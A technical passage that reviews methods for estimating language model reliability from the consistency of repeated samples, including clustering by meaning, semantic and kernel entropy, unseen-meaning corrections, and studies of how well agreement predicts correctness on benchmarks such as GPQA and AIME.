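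Ravuri tested the method with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, two models from 2024. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, GPT-4o solved 84.9% on a single attempt. With grouping and a threshold that kept errors among the returned programs to about 2%, it solved 85.2%. In the four tasks where a wrong program still passed the threshold, the model had misread the instructions. One task was to sort numbers by the sum of their digits, but the instructions didn't explain how to treat a minus sign. Adding a clarifying sentence to each of the four tasks led to correct programs.

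LiveCodeBench has harder problems, and Ravuri pooled 50 programs from each model for every task. The results for all 219 tasks were:

| Rule | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Take one program at random | 34% |
| Always take the largest cluster | 49% |
| Withhold small clusters, at most 2% of returned programs wrong | 31% |
| Withhold small clusters, no returned program wrong | 15% |

The thesis's main figures of 36.8% and 15.6% for the last two rules exclude seven tasks that accept several different outputs, where correct programs can fall into different clusters. Ravuri also chose the thresholds on the same tasks he used to report the results, so the results look better than they would on new tasks. The error-free result covers 33 tasks. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, zero errors in 33 tasks would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

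Most errors that remained in sizeable clusters came from programs that ignored the same constraint or used the same unsuitable algorithm. The method also needs many model calls. With 100 programs and 50 tests, each task takes 150 calls and 5,000 program runs, though the runs are usually quick.

### Order, partial answers and refusals

Comparing a new answer with only one representative of each group is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Equivalence is transitive when it means that programs produce identical outputs, but judgements about whether free-text answers match often aren't, especially when some answers are less precise than others.

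Farquhar and colleagues cite a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Llama 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. Strict entailment separated the year from the full date, since the year does not imply the day, and the model appeared uncertain although its answers were compatible. Whether to merge such answers depends on the use, since a reader curious about broadcasting history may need only the year, while a lawyer checking a deadline needs the day.

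For short answers about biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser check, in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This merges "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it makes the result depend on the order of the answers. If a third sample is "3 March 1998" and "1998" comes first and becomes the representative, both full dates match it and all three answers share a cluster, even though the dates contradict each other. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins its cluster but "3 March 1998" does not. The agreement rate is 1.0 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

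Shuffling the answers and grouping them again can show whether their order affects the groups, and it requires no new samples. Another approach is to use all the pairwise judgements before forming any cluster. Average linkage does this, so its result doesn't depend on the order of the answers, except when there are ties. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which favours groups with many matches inside them and few between them. This makes one mistaken match less likely to join two groups. Both methods require comparing every pair of answers, and neither determines whether a year and a full date should count as the same answer.

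Refusals need a separate rule. Ten samples that all mean "I don't know" form one cluster with an agreement rate of 1.0 but contain no answer to accept. If six samples name Sydney and four refuse, the rate for Sydney is 0.6 over all samples and 1.0 over those that answered. Reporting both figures keeps the refusals visible. Farquhar and colleagues assigned maximum uncertainty when more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". Searching for such phrases can mistake an answer for a refusal, since "the cause is unknown" is sometimes the right answer to a medical question.

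Developers also need to know how published results treat refusals. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false output, labels refusals separately and excludes them when scoring the methods. This prevents refusals from distorting the comparison of right and wrong answers, but a deployed system must still handle the questions its model refuses.

### Splitting long answers into claims

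Grouping whole answers by meaning works poorly when the answers are paragraphs long. Suppose ten summaries of a medicine agree on nine facts but give different doses. Strict entailment separates summaries with different doses, which hides their agreement on the other facts. Grouping by embedding similarity may put all ten in one cluster and hide the disagreement about the dose. Longer answers also agree less often under strict entailment simply because they contain more claims. If each of ten claims matches its most common version 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten match in only about 35% of answers.

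The remedy is to compare claims instead of whole answers. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 21 short biographies written by GPT-4, which contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. They first considered generating each sentence again, but the new sentence might describe the person's family where the original described a profession. The difference would reveal nothing about whether the model was sure of either fact. They used questions to keep the comparison on one subject:

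1. A language model splits the biography into separate claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The software groups the three answers together with the original claim and measures how widely they spread.
5. The average over the six questions becomes the claim's uncertainty score.

For a claim that someone was born in Leeds, one question might ask for the person's birthplace. Answers of "Leeds", "Leeds" and "York" would cast some doubt on that claim without affecting the score for a claim about the person's profession. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with how the model had split the text in every case. Most of the errors came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

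This method takes roughly 144 calls per biography, not counting entailment checks. One call splits the text into about seven claims. Each claim then needs two calls to write questions, with three questions in each, and 18 calls to answer them. Resampling the whole biography ten times would take ten calls.

A method that Li and colleagues include in their benchmark as SelfCheckGPT takes less computation. It checks whether independently sampled responses support or contradict the main one. Checking seven claims against ten extra biographies would need 70 comparisons but only ten new generations. However, some of those biographies may not mention the claim at all. Li and colleagues graded whole responses because smaller units are hard to define consistently across tasks as different as summaries, code and mathematical reasoning. A developer can limit the computation by splitting out and grouping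 only the claims that would do harm if wrong, such as the dose in a medical summary.

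## How the groups become a consistency score

A formula turns the sizes of the clusters into a score. A person grouped the ten answers about Australia's capital into clusters of seven for Sydney, two for Canberra and one for Melbourne. Most of the values calculated below use this 7/2/1 split.

### Agreement, entropy and gap

Let pᵢ be the share of samples in cluster i, counting from the largest. The three simplest scores are

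agreement rate = p₁

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

gap = p₁ − p₂

For the 7/2/1 split, the agreement rate is 0.70 and the gap is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when all the samples agree and rises as they spread out, so a high value means low confidence. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, when all ten differ. Dividing 0.80 by that maximum gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

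| Split of ten samples | Agreement rate | Entropy (nats) | Entropy ÷ ln 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/3 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 7/2/1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 7/1/1/1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 5/5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 5/1/1/1/1/1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The agreement rate depends only on the largest cluster, so it is the same for the first three splits. The gap also depends on the second-largest cluster, and entropy depends on every cluster. These two measures rank the first three splits in opposite orders. The gap ranks 7/1/1/1 as most trustworthy because no other answer comes close to the top one, while entropy favors 7/3 because the model gave only two distinct answers. The measures disagree most on the 5/5 split, which has a gap of zero, the lowest possible, but lower entropy than the 7/2/1 split.

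Published entropy scores don't all use the same divisor. Lyu and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers, then subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence. For a 7/2/1 split, they divide by ln 3 and get 0.27, whereas dividing by ln 10 would give 0.65. A 7/3 split has lower entropy than 7/2/1, but its confidence under their formula is only 0.12. A 5/5 split and ten different answers both get zero. When all the samples agree, the formula divides zero by zero, so the software needs a separate rule that sets the confidence to 1.

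*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) replaces ordinary entropy with quadratic Rényi entropy, −ln Σᵢ pᵢ². In the example, the squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random in these proportions match. The score is −ln 0.54 ≈ 0.62. Squaring the shares makes rare answers, such as the single Melbourne answer, count for less than they do in ordinary entropy.

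### Two forms of semantic entropy

The value of 0.80 above is the count-based form of semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy. It needs only the text of the answers. The other form weights each answer by the probability that the model assigned to it:

1. Record the probability of every token in each sampled answer.
2. Average the logarithms of those probabilities and convert the average back into a probability.
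3. Add up the results within each cluster.
4. Divide each cluster's total by the sum over all clusters, so that the shares add up to 1.
5. Compute the entropy of the shares.

Step 2 is called length normalisation. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35, while a one-token answer has 0.9. Averaging gives both answers 0.9, so an answer doesn't look less certain just because it is long. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that length normalisation has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

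Suppose that after step 2 each Sydney answer has a probability of 0.6, each Canberra answer 0.3 and the Melbourne answer 0.2. The cluster totals are 4.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which give shares of 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04. The semantic entropy is 0.53 nats, compared with 0.80 when calculated from the counts.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe et al.) found that counting answers and weighting them by token probability produced almost identical cluster shares on average. The probabilities helped mainly when a very rare answer came up in a small sample, because they reduced its weight. A developer whose provider hides token probabilities therefore loses little by counting answers instead.

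### How well semantic entropy has detected errors

Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024. They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

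They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five datasets. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google search queries and arithmetic word problems. For each question they drew ten samples at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 graded against the reference answer. They left out the background passages that come with some datasets because the models made too few errors to study when given them.

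Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687. The count-based form of semantic entropy did about as well as the probability-weighted form.

Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question. If the temperature-0.1 answer had been Canberra, it would have received the same 0.80 as Sydney. The share of samples in each answer's own cluster differs between the two, at 0.2 and 0.7.

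Later tests have been less favourable to semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues compared 11 methods on newer open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. They ranked the methods by how often each had a higher AUROC than the others, allowing for sampling error. Both forms of semantic entropy ranked between 7th and 11th. Entropy over exact wordings, which treats every paraphrase as a different answer, ranked 3rd or 4th, reversing the 2024 result. Hoche and colleagues also found an average AUROC of 0.610 for semantic entropy with an entailment classifier, well below 0.790.

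*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports an even worse result. On four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.688 for having the model evaluate its own answer. This is weak evidence about larger models, and the study used only 50 questions in each of three subject areas. The rate of false answers also varied 37-fold between the areas, so the pooled figures partly reflect differences between subjects.

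### Scores without hard clusters

All the scores so far treat two answers as either the same or different. In the earlier question about BSkyB's launch, for example, "1998" and "1 October 1998" had to count as either one answer or two. Other methods measure how similar each pair of answers is and compute a score from those similarities.

*Generating with Confidence* (2023) treats the answers as points in a network, joined by lines whose weights show how similar they are. The steps, as McCabe and colleagues set them out, are:

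1. Estimate the probability that each answer entails the other, and average the two directions to get a weight wᵢⱼ.
2. Add up the weights for each answer to get its degree dᵢ.
3. Put the weights in a matrix W and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, then compute the normalised graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
4. Find the eigenvalues λᵢ of L, numbers that describe how the network is connected, and compute U = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − λᵢ).

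U estimates the number of different meanings. *Position* (2026) explains this with the classical result that, in a network whose lines are all equally strong, the Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for each separate group. If the weights in the Australian example are 1 between answers that name the same city, 1 between each answer and itself, and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are three zeros and seven ones, so U is exactly 3.

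Two answers with similarity w count as U = 2/(1 + w) meanings. For example, if "1998" and "1 October 1998" have a similarity of 0.5, they count as about 1.33 meanings.

Small errors in similarity can change U substantially. If the classifier gives a weight of 0.2 to every pair of answers that name different cities, U falls from 3 to 1.83. U can also fail to reflect differences in cluster size. With weights of exactly 0 and 1, a 7/2/1 split and a 4/3/3 split both score 3, although Sydney has a much clearer lead in the first.

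The same matrix can rate individual answers. Its eigenvectors, the directions that go with the eigenvalues, give each answer a position, and *Generating with Confidence* treats a greater distance from the average position as a sign of lower confidence. With weights of 0 and 1 and three eigenvectors, the distances are 0.21 for a Sydney answer, 0.63 for a Canberra answer and 0.95 for Melbourne. The distances rank the answers but are not probabilities, and *Generating with Confidence* calls such scores hardly interpretable until someone calibrates them against graded answers.

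*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) instead extends entropy to partial similarity. It uses a kernel, a matrix K of similarities with no negative eigenvalues, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The score is the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

VNE(K) = −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K.

If answers in the same city cluster have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, dividing the similarity matrix by ten, the number of answers, gives a kernel whose non-zero eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The von Neumann entropy is then 0.80, the same as the semantic entropy. The two BSkyB answers, with a similarity of 0.5, give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56. Hard clustering would give 0 if it grouped them together or 0.69 if it separated them.

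The developer has to choose how to measure similarity and how to build the kernel. In the version McCabe and colleagues tested, a classifier compares each pair of answers in both directions, scoring 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The pair's weight is the sum of the two scores. "Sydney" and "Sydney, which is also the country's largest city" get 1.5 out of 2, although strict clustering would separate them. A formula called the heat kernel then spreads similarity through the network by an amount the developer also sets.

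This version of kernel language entropy and the eigenvalue score U both ranked between 1st and 3rd among the 11 methods, ahead of semantic entropy. Both still measure only how the answers group. *Position* argues that scores of this kind are unsupervised clustering, or grouping data without labels marking what is correct.

### Allowing for meanings not yet sampled

Ten samples may miss some of the answers that a model would give if asked more often. Suppose a model has five possible answers, where the second is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on. The rarest has a probability of about 0.09, so on average it appears less than once in ten samples.

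Count-based entropy is too low on average because a sample can miss some of the model's possible answers. If a model names Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.80. The average estimate is 0.58 from five samples, 0.69 from ten and 0.75 from twenty.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution, the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of clusters with only one member, f₁:

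estimated probability of unseen meanings = f₁/n

Melbourne is the only singleton in the example, so the estimated chance that the next answer would name a new city is 1/10. The remaining 0.9 is the sample's estimated coverage, which is different from the coverage of an acceptance rule. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 3.33. This assumes that unseen meanings are about as likely as the observed ones. If they are rarer, there could be many more of them within the same 10%.

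The Chao–Shen formula uses coverage C to correct the entropy:

H = −Σᵢ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ]

It scales down the observed shares to leave room for unseen meanings, then gives extra weight to meanings that a sample of size n could easily have missed. In the example, it raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00.

The Good–Turing total fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, because its formula divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with the eigenvalue score, U. Their hybrid uses the larger of the two estimates of the number of meanings, or U alone when all the answers differ. They tested the resulting entropy on five models and four datasets, comparing estimates from ten samples with probability-weighted semantic entropy from a hundred. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions,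 the error fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily detect errors much better. The hybrid estimate of the number of meanings ranked between 1st and 4th, and the hybrid entropy ranked 4th or 5th. But the Good–Turing and Chao–Shen scores that don't use U ranked between 7th and 11th, as did ordinary semantic entropy. This suggests that most of the improvement in detecting errors came from using degrees of similarity rather than from correcting for unseen answers.

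The correction also has no effect when all ten samples agree. No meaning appears exactly once, so the estimated probability of unseen meanings is zero, even though an answer the model gives 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples.

### How sample count and grouping change the scores

Suppose a developer doubles the number of samples and gets 14, 4 and 2 answers in the three clusters. The agreement rate, entropy and gap stay the same because the proportions do. Entropy divided by its maximum falls from 0.35 to 0.27 because the maximum rises to ln 20. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 0.1 to zero because Melbourne is no longer a singleton. The developer therefore needs to set new thresholds for these two scores whenever the number of samples changes.

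How the answers are grouped has an even larger effect. The table shows the scores for the four groupings of the Australian answers from the previous section.

| Grouping rule | Split | Agreement rate | Entropy (nats) | Gap | Unseen probability | Estimated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2 and eight singles | 0.2 | 2.16 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 45 |
| Strict two-way entailment | 6/2/1/1 | 0.6 | 1.09 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
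| A person's reading | 7/2/1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Loose embedding threshold | 9/1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

The last two columns use the Good–Turing formulas, which are especially sensitive to grouping errors because wrongly splitting a cluster often creates singletons. Exact matching produces eight singletons, which leads to an estimate that the model has 45 different answers to a question about one city. A developer should fix the grouping before correcting for unseen meanings.

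McCabe and colleagues also varied the embedding threshold in their comparison with a person's clusters. On questions where the answers had more than one meaning, a threshold equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.95 matched the person on 82% of pairs, compared with 66% at 0.85. Normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and near 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.71 at the higher threshold to 0.27 at the lower one.

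### Which score works best as a confidence

Lyu and colleagues compared agreement, entropy and the gap on 11 models and nine reasoning datasets, mostly arithmetic and multi-step questions. They drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4 and used each score directly as the probability that the most common answer was right. The table gives Brier scores for six of the models, where lower is better. The last column shows the best result from token probabilities, the model's stated confidence or its own true-or-false judgement, though they did not test all of these on every model.

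| Model | Agreement | Entropy | Gap | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.478 |
| Olmo-7B, also trained on human preferences | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 |

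All three scores beat the alternatives on these models, and the differences among the three are small by comparison. Lyu and colleagues recommend entropy or the gap for models trained on human preferences, and agreement for the others. They warn that the direct evidence for this distinction comes from one pair of models, the two versions of Olmo in the table.

In the example, the choice of consistency score affects the Brier score. Sydney is wrong, so the agreement rate of 0.70 has a squared error of 0.49, the gap of 0.50 has an error of 0.25, and their version of entropy, which gives a confidence of 0.27, has an error of only 0.07. If Sydney had been right, the errors would have been 0.09, 0.25 and 0.53. The gap can never exceed the agreement rate, and their entropy score is often lower too, so both may do better on some models only because they reduce overconfidence. Adjusting the agreement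 rate using a batch of graded answers could have the same effect.

Agreement was better calibrated in larger models. Its Brier score fell from 0.232 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, generally made calibration worse, raising Mistral-7B's score from 0.183 to 0.216. In a separate test with GPT-3.5-turbo, three to five samples were much better than one, and the improvement usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

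### Whether the scores match people's judgements

A score can also be judged by whether it matches how consistent the answers look to people. In *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), three open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 100 prompts ten times each. Half the prompts were questions about a short story, and half came from real conversations with chatbots. Wu and colleagues recruited 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and the ratings were averaged after dropping the highest and lowest.

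A prompt's consistency is the average similarity over all pairs of its answers. If two answers score 1 for naming the same city and 0 otherwise, the 7/2/1 split has 22 matching pairs out of 45, a consistency of 0.49. This is much lower than the agreement rate of 0.70 because a single odd answer differs from all nine others.

Wu and colleagues compared automatic scores with the ratings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scores rank everything in the same order. The best existing method, which compares embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder model, reached about 0.80. A combination of 16 scores based on token probabilities and the raw scores behind them did about as well, and both did better than semantic entropy. Because the ratings measure degrees of similarity, they may favour methods that do the same over those that sort answers into clusters.

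The automatic scores matched human judgments less well on real prompts. For pairs of Llama answers, Universal Sentence Encoder's correlation with those judgments was 0.91 on the story questions and 0.70 on the chatbot prompts. Many real prompts are open-ended, such as "How can LLMs help users in their daily life?", and ten good answers to that question may have little in common.

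## How well agreement predicts correctness

The largest cluster of samples estimates a model's most frequent answer to a question, or mode. Taking more samples identifies the mode more reliably but doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

### What more samples can settle

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that when a model has a single most probable answer to a question, the accuracy of the vote on that question tends to 1 as samples are added if that answer is right, and to 0 if it is wrong. Over a whole set of questions, accuracy therefore approaches the share whose most probable answer is right.

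The number of samples needed for a vote to reliably pick the model's most likely answer depends on how far that answer leads the runner-up. If a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "Rome" with probability 0.4, about 240 samples are needed for a 95% chance that "Paris" gets more votes. If the lead is 0.05 instead of 0.1, about 970 are needed. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) derives the general rule that the number grows with the inverse square of the lead. If the right answer in the first example is "Rome", a single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote among 240 samples is right only about 5% of the time.

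Bay and Yearick sampled 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The most common answer was right on 45% of problems, and this figure hardly improved after about 64 samples, although the right answer appeared at least once on 88% of problems. More than half of the samples gave the right answer on only 20% of problems. So in more than half of the cases where the most common answer was right, at most half of the samples gave it, and a rule requiring 80% agreement would have withheld it.

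Accuracy can also rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues that found this pattern. They attribute it to a mix of easy questions, where extra votes help, and hard questions, where extra votes hurt.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counts the questions on which voting lowers accuracy, using 64 answers to each of the 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond. A vote among 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions with Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% with Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting raised accuracy on a few questions by as much as 66 to 70 percentage points.

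### Why the same signal can be worth more or less

The probability that a high-agreement answer is correct also depends on the model's overall accuracy. Suppose 80% of a model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones reach the agreement threshold. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions at three levels of overall accuracy.

| Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
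|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 720 | 30 | 96% |
| 70% | 560 | 90 | 86% |
| 40% | 320 | 180 | 64% |

If a is the overall accuracy, h the share of right answers that reach the threshold and f the share of wrong answers that do, then

share of accepted answers that are right = ha / (ha + f(1 − a))

The AUROC of this accept-or-withhold signal is 0.75 in all three rows because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. A developer who knows only that agreement has an AUROC of 0.75 therefore can't tell whether one in 25 accepted answers will be wrong or more than one in three. In practice, h and f also vary across models and tasks.

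### A large test on hard questions

Ding analysed the coursework of 53 graduate students in computer science. Each student compared two setups on the same questions, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1.0. Some compared OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano with the larger gpt-4.1-mini, some compared mini answering directly with mini reasoning step by step, and some compared mini with the full gpt-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The students collected 265,000 samples on 394 different questions.

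For each setup and benchmark, Ding computed the Spearman correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was right. All 12 correlations were positive, from 0.20 to 0.59. They can be converted approximately to AUROC:

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + ρ / √(12q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation and q is the share of majority answers that are right. The formula assumes that no two agreement rates are equal, and ties bring the result closer to 0.5. It gives at most about 0.62 in the weakest case, gpt-4.1 on GPQA, and 0.87 in the strongest, mini on AIME.

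The table covers four of the six setups. The first four numeric columns are for GPQA, and the fourth can be calculated from the first three.

| Setup | Majority right | At least 80% agreement | Right among those | Right among the rest | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 32% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
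| mini, step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 38% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| gpt-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 35% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. On GPQA, 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). About 83% of its right answers reached the agreement threshold, but so did about 71% of its wrong ones. For mini reasoning step by step, the figures were about 73% and 39%, so the threshold separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

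Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA. An AIME answer can be any of about a thousand numbers, and Ding found that the wrong ones were often scattered. On GPQA, many errors recurred regardless of who ran the test. For 28% of the GPQA questions put to gpt-4.1, every runner who tried the question got at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of the samples correct. The runners had written their own prompts, so one badly worded prompt can't explain these errors. Faults in the answer key may explain some of them, since Ding considers a minority of the questions ambiguous or mislabelled.

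Bahuguna's smaller models provide an independent check on the same benchmark. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% when agreement was between 50% and 75%. Llama was less accurate in the higher-agreement group (28.6%) than in the lower one (33.3%), but the higher group had only 35 questions, and the model did little better than guessing overall.

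### Shuffled options, other signals and routing

Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options. Ding ran mini and gpt-4.1 on 48 questions with the options in their original order and in two random ones. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% or 16% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. Shuffling also lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and gpt-4.1's from 46% to 39%, but with so few questions the confidence intervals for mini overlap.

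Other measures of confidence did no better on hard questions. On 50 GPQA questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with mini's agreement rate, 0.21 with its stated confidence, and 0.19 with the probability that it judged its own answer true. Averaging the rankings from all three did not improve the correlation, which was 0.30, but cut the expected calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13. The differences in correlation are well within the margin of error for 50 questions.

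Ding also simulated a router that sends questions with low agreement to a more expensive model. At its best setting, the router got 36% of majority answers right, compared with 34% when the questions to send were chosen at random. Using mini for every question got 40% right. The router did worse because it sent hard questions to gpt-4.1, which got only 33% right when used for every question. Ding labels these as GPQA results, but they are much closer to an average over GPQA and AIME, since mini alone scored above 50% on GPQA. Routing did worse than always using mini whichever label is correct, but that result depends on the more expensive model being no better than the cheaper one, which a developer can check before building a router.

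### The check on Claude models

To see whether the pattern was specific to OpenAI's models, Ding asked three of Anthropic's Claude models 48 of the GPQA questions, ten separate times each. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable, had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Its correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the mid-range model, had a correlation of 0.74, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, had a correlation of 0.29, and 43% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

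Opus, like gpt-4.1, was the most consistent model in its family but not the most accurate. The evidence is weak. Sonnet scored 63% and Opus 58%, a difference of two questions. Ding also could not control the Claude models' temperature or stop them from reasoning before they answered, so the Claude results can't be compared directly with those for gpt-4.1.

He also looked at questions that gpt-4.1 and a Claude model both got wrong. Gpt-4.1 and Haiku chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 such questions, and gpt-4.1 and Sonnet on 10 of 14. If the models' wrong answers were randomly reshuffled, they would match only 31% and 38% of the time, respectively. Gpt-4.1 and Opus matched on 6 of 12, which could be chance. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore not independent confirmation either.

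### How far Ding's results can be trusted

Nobody recorded which version of each model the students used or when they ran it. Ding partly made up for this by repeating the comparison of mini and gpt-4.1 himself on 48 GPQA questions, using named versions from April 2025 and 20 samples per question. Gpt-4.1 again had higher average agreement, 0.89 against 0.82, and both models got 48% right. Agreement was again less correlated with correctness for gpt-4.1, at 0.35 against 0.41, but in a test this small the difference could easily be chance.

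The students may have shared code or ideas, so their runs were not fully independent. Ding chose which comparisons to emphasise after seeing earlier analyses, and he describes the p-values for them as descriptive. The number of samples also makes the study look more precise than it is. Bay and Yearick show that, for estimating accuracy over a benchmark, n answers to each question are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

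independent answers per question, where r is the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same question. In the logs they analysed, r was between 0.41 and 0.61, so even 10,000 answers to each question were worth only about two. The precision of Ding's results depends much more on having 394 questions than on having 265,000 samples.

Results on multiple-choice and whole-number answers also provide little evidence about summaries or code. Ding's main study did not include models trained to reason at length, which may behave differently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that switching on a model's reasoning mode made its wrong answers more likely to match each other.

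### When all the samples fall in one cluster

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested more varied tasks at BNY, an American bank. They ran GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets of 30 to 200 examples, five of them public and two that the team made from financial and regulatory texts. They usually drew ten samples at temperature 1.0 and grouped them by embedding similarity. GPT-4.1 judged an answer "hallucinated" if it contained false or unsupported claims.

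The table gives AUROC on GPT-5.4 for four of the 13 methods. The semantic entropy here is the count-based form. Von Neumann entropy uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of clusters.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | Token score | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law knowledge | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.629 |
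| Summaries of financial texts | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.630 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.660 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.625 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.808 |

Semantic entropy predicted correctness about as well as guessing on four of the seven datasets, and its AUROC never exceeded 0.624. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790, but they used older models, different questions and an entailment check to group the answers, so it is unclear whether the change of models caused the drop.

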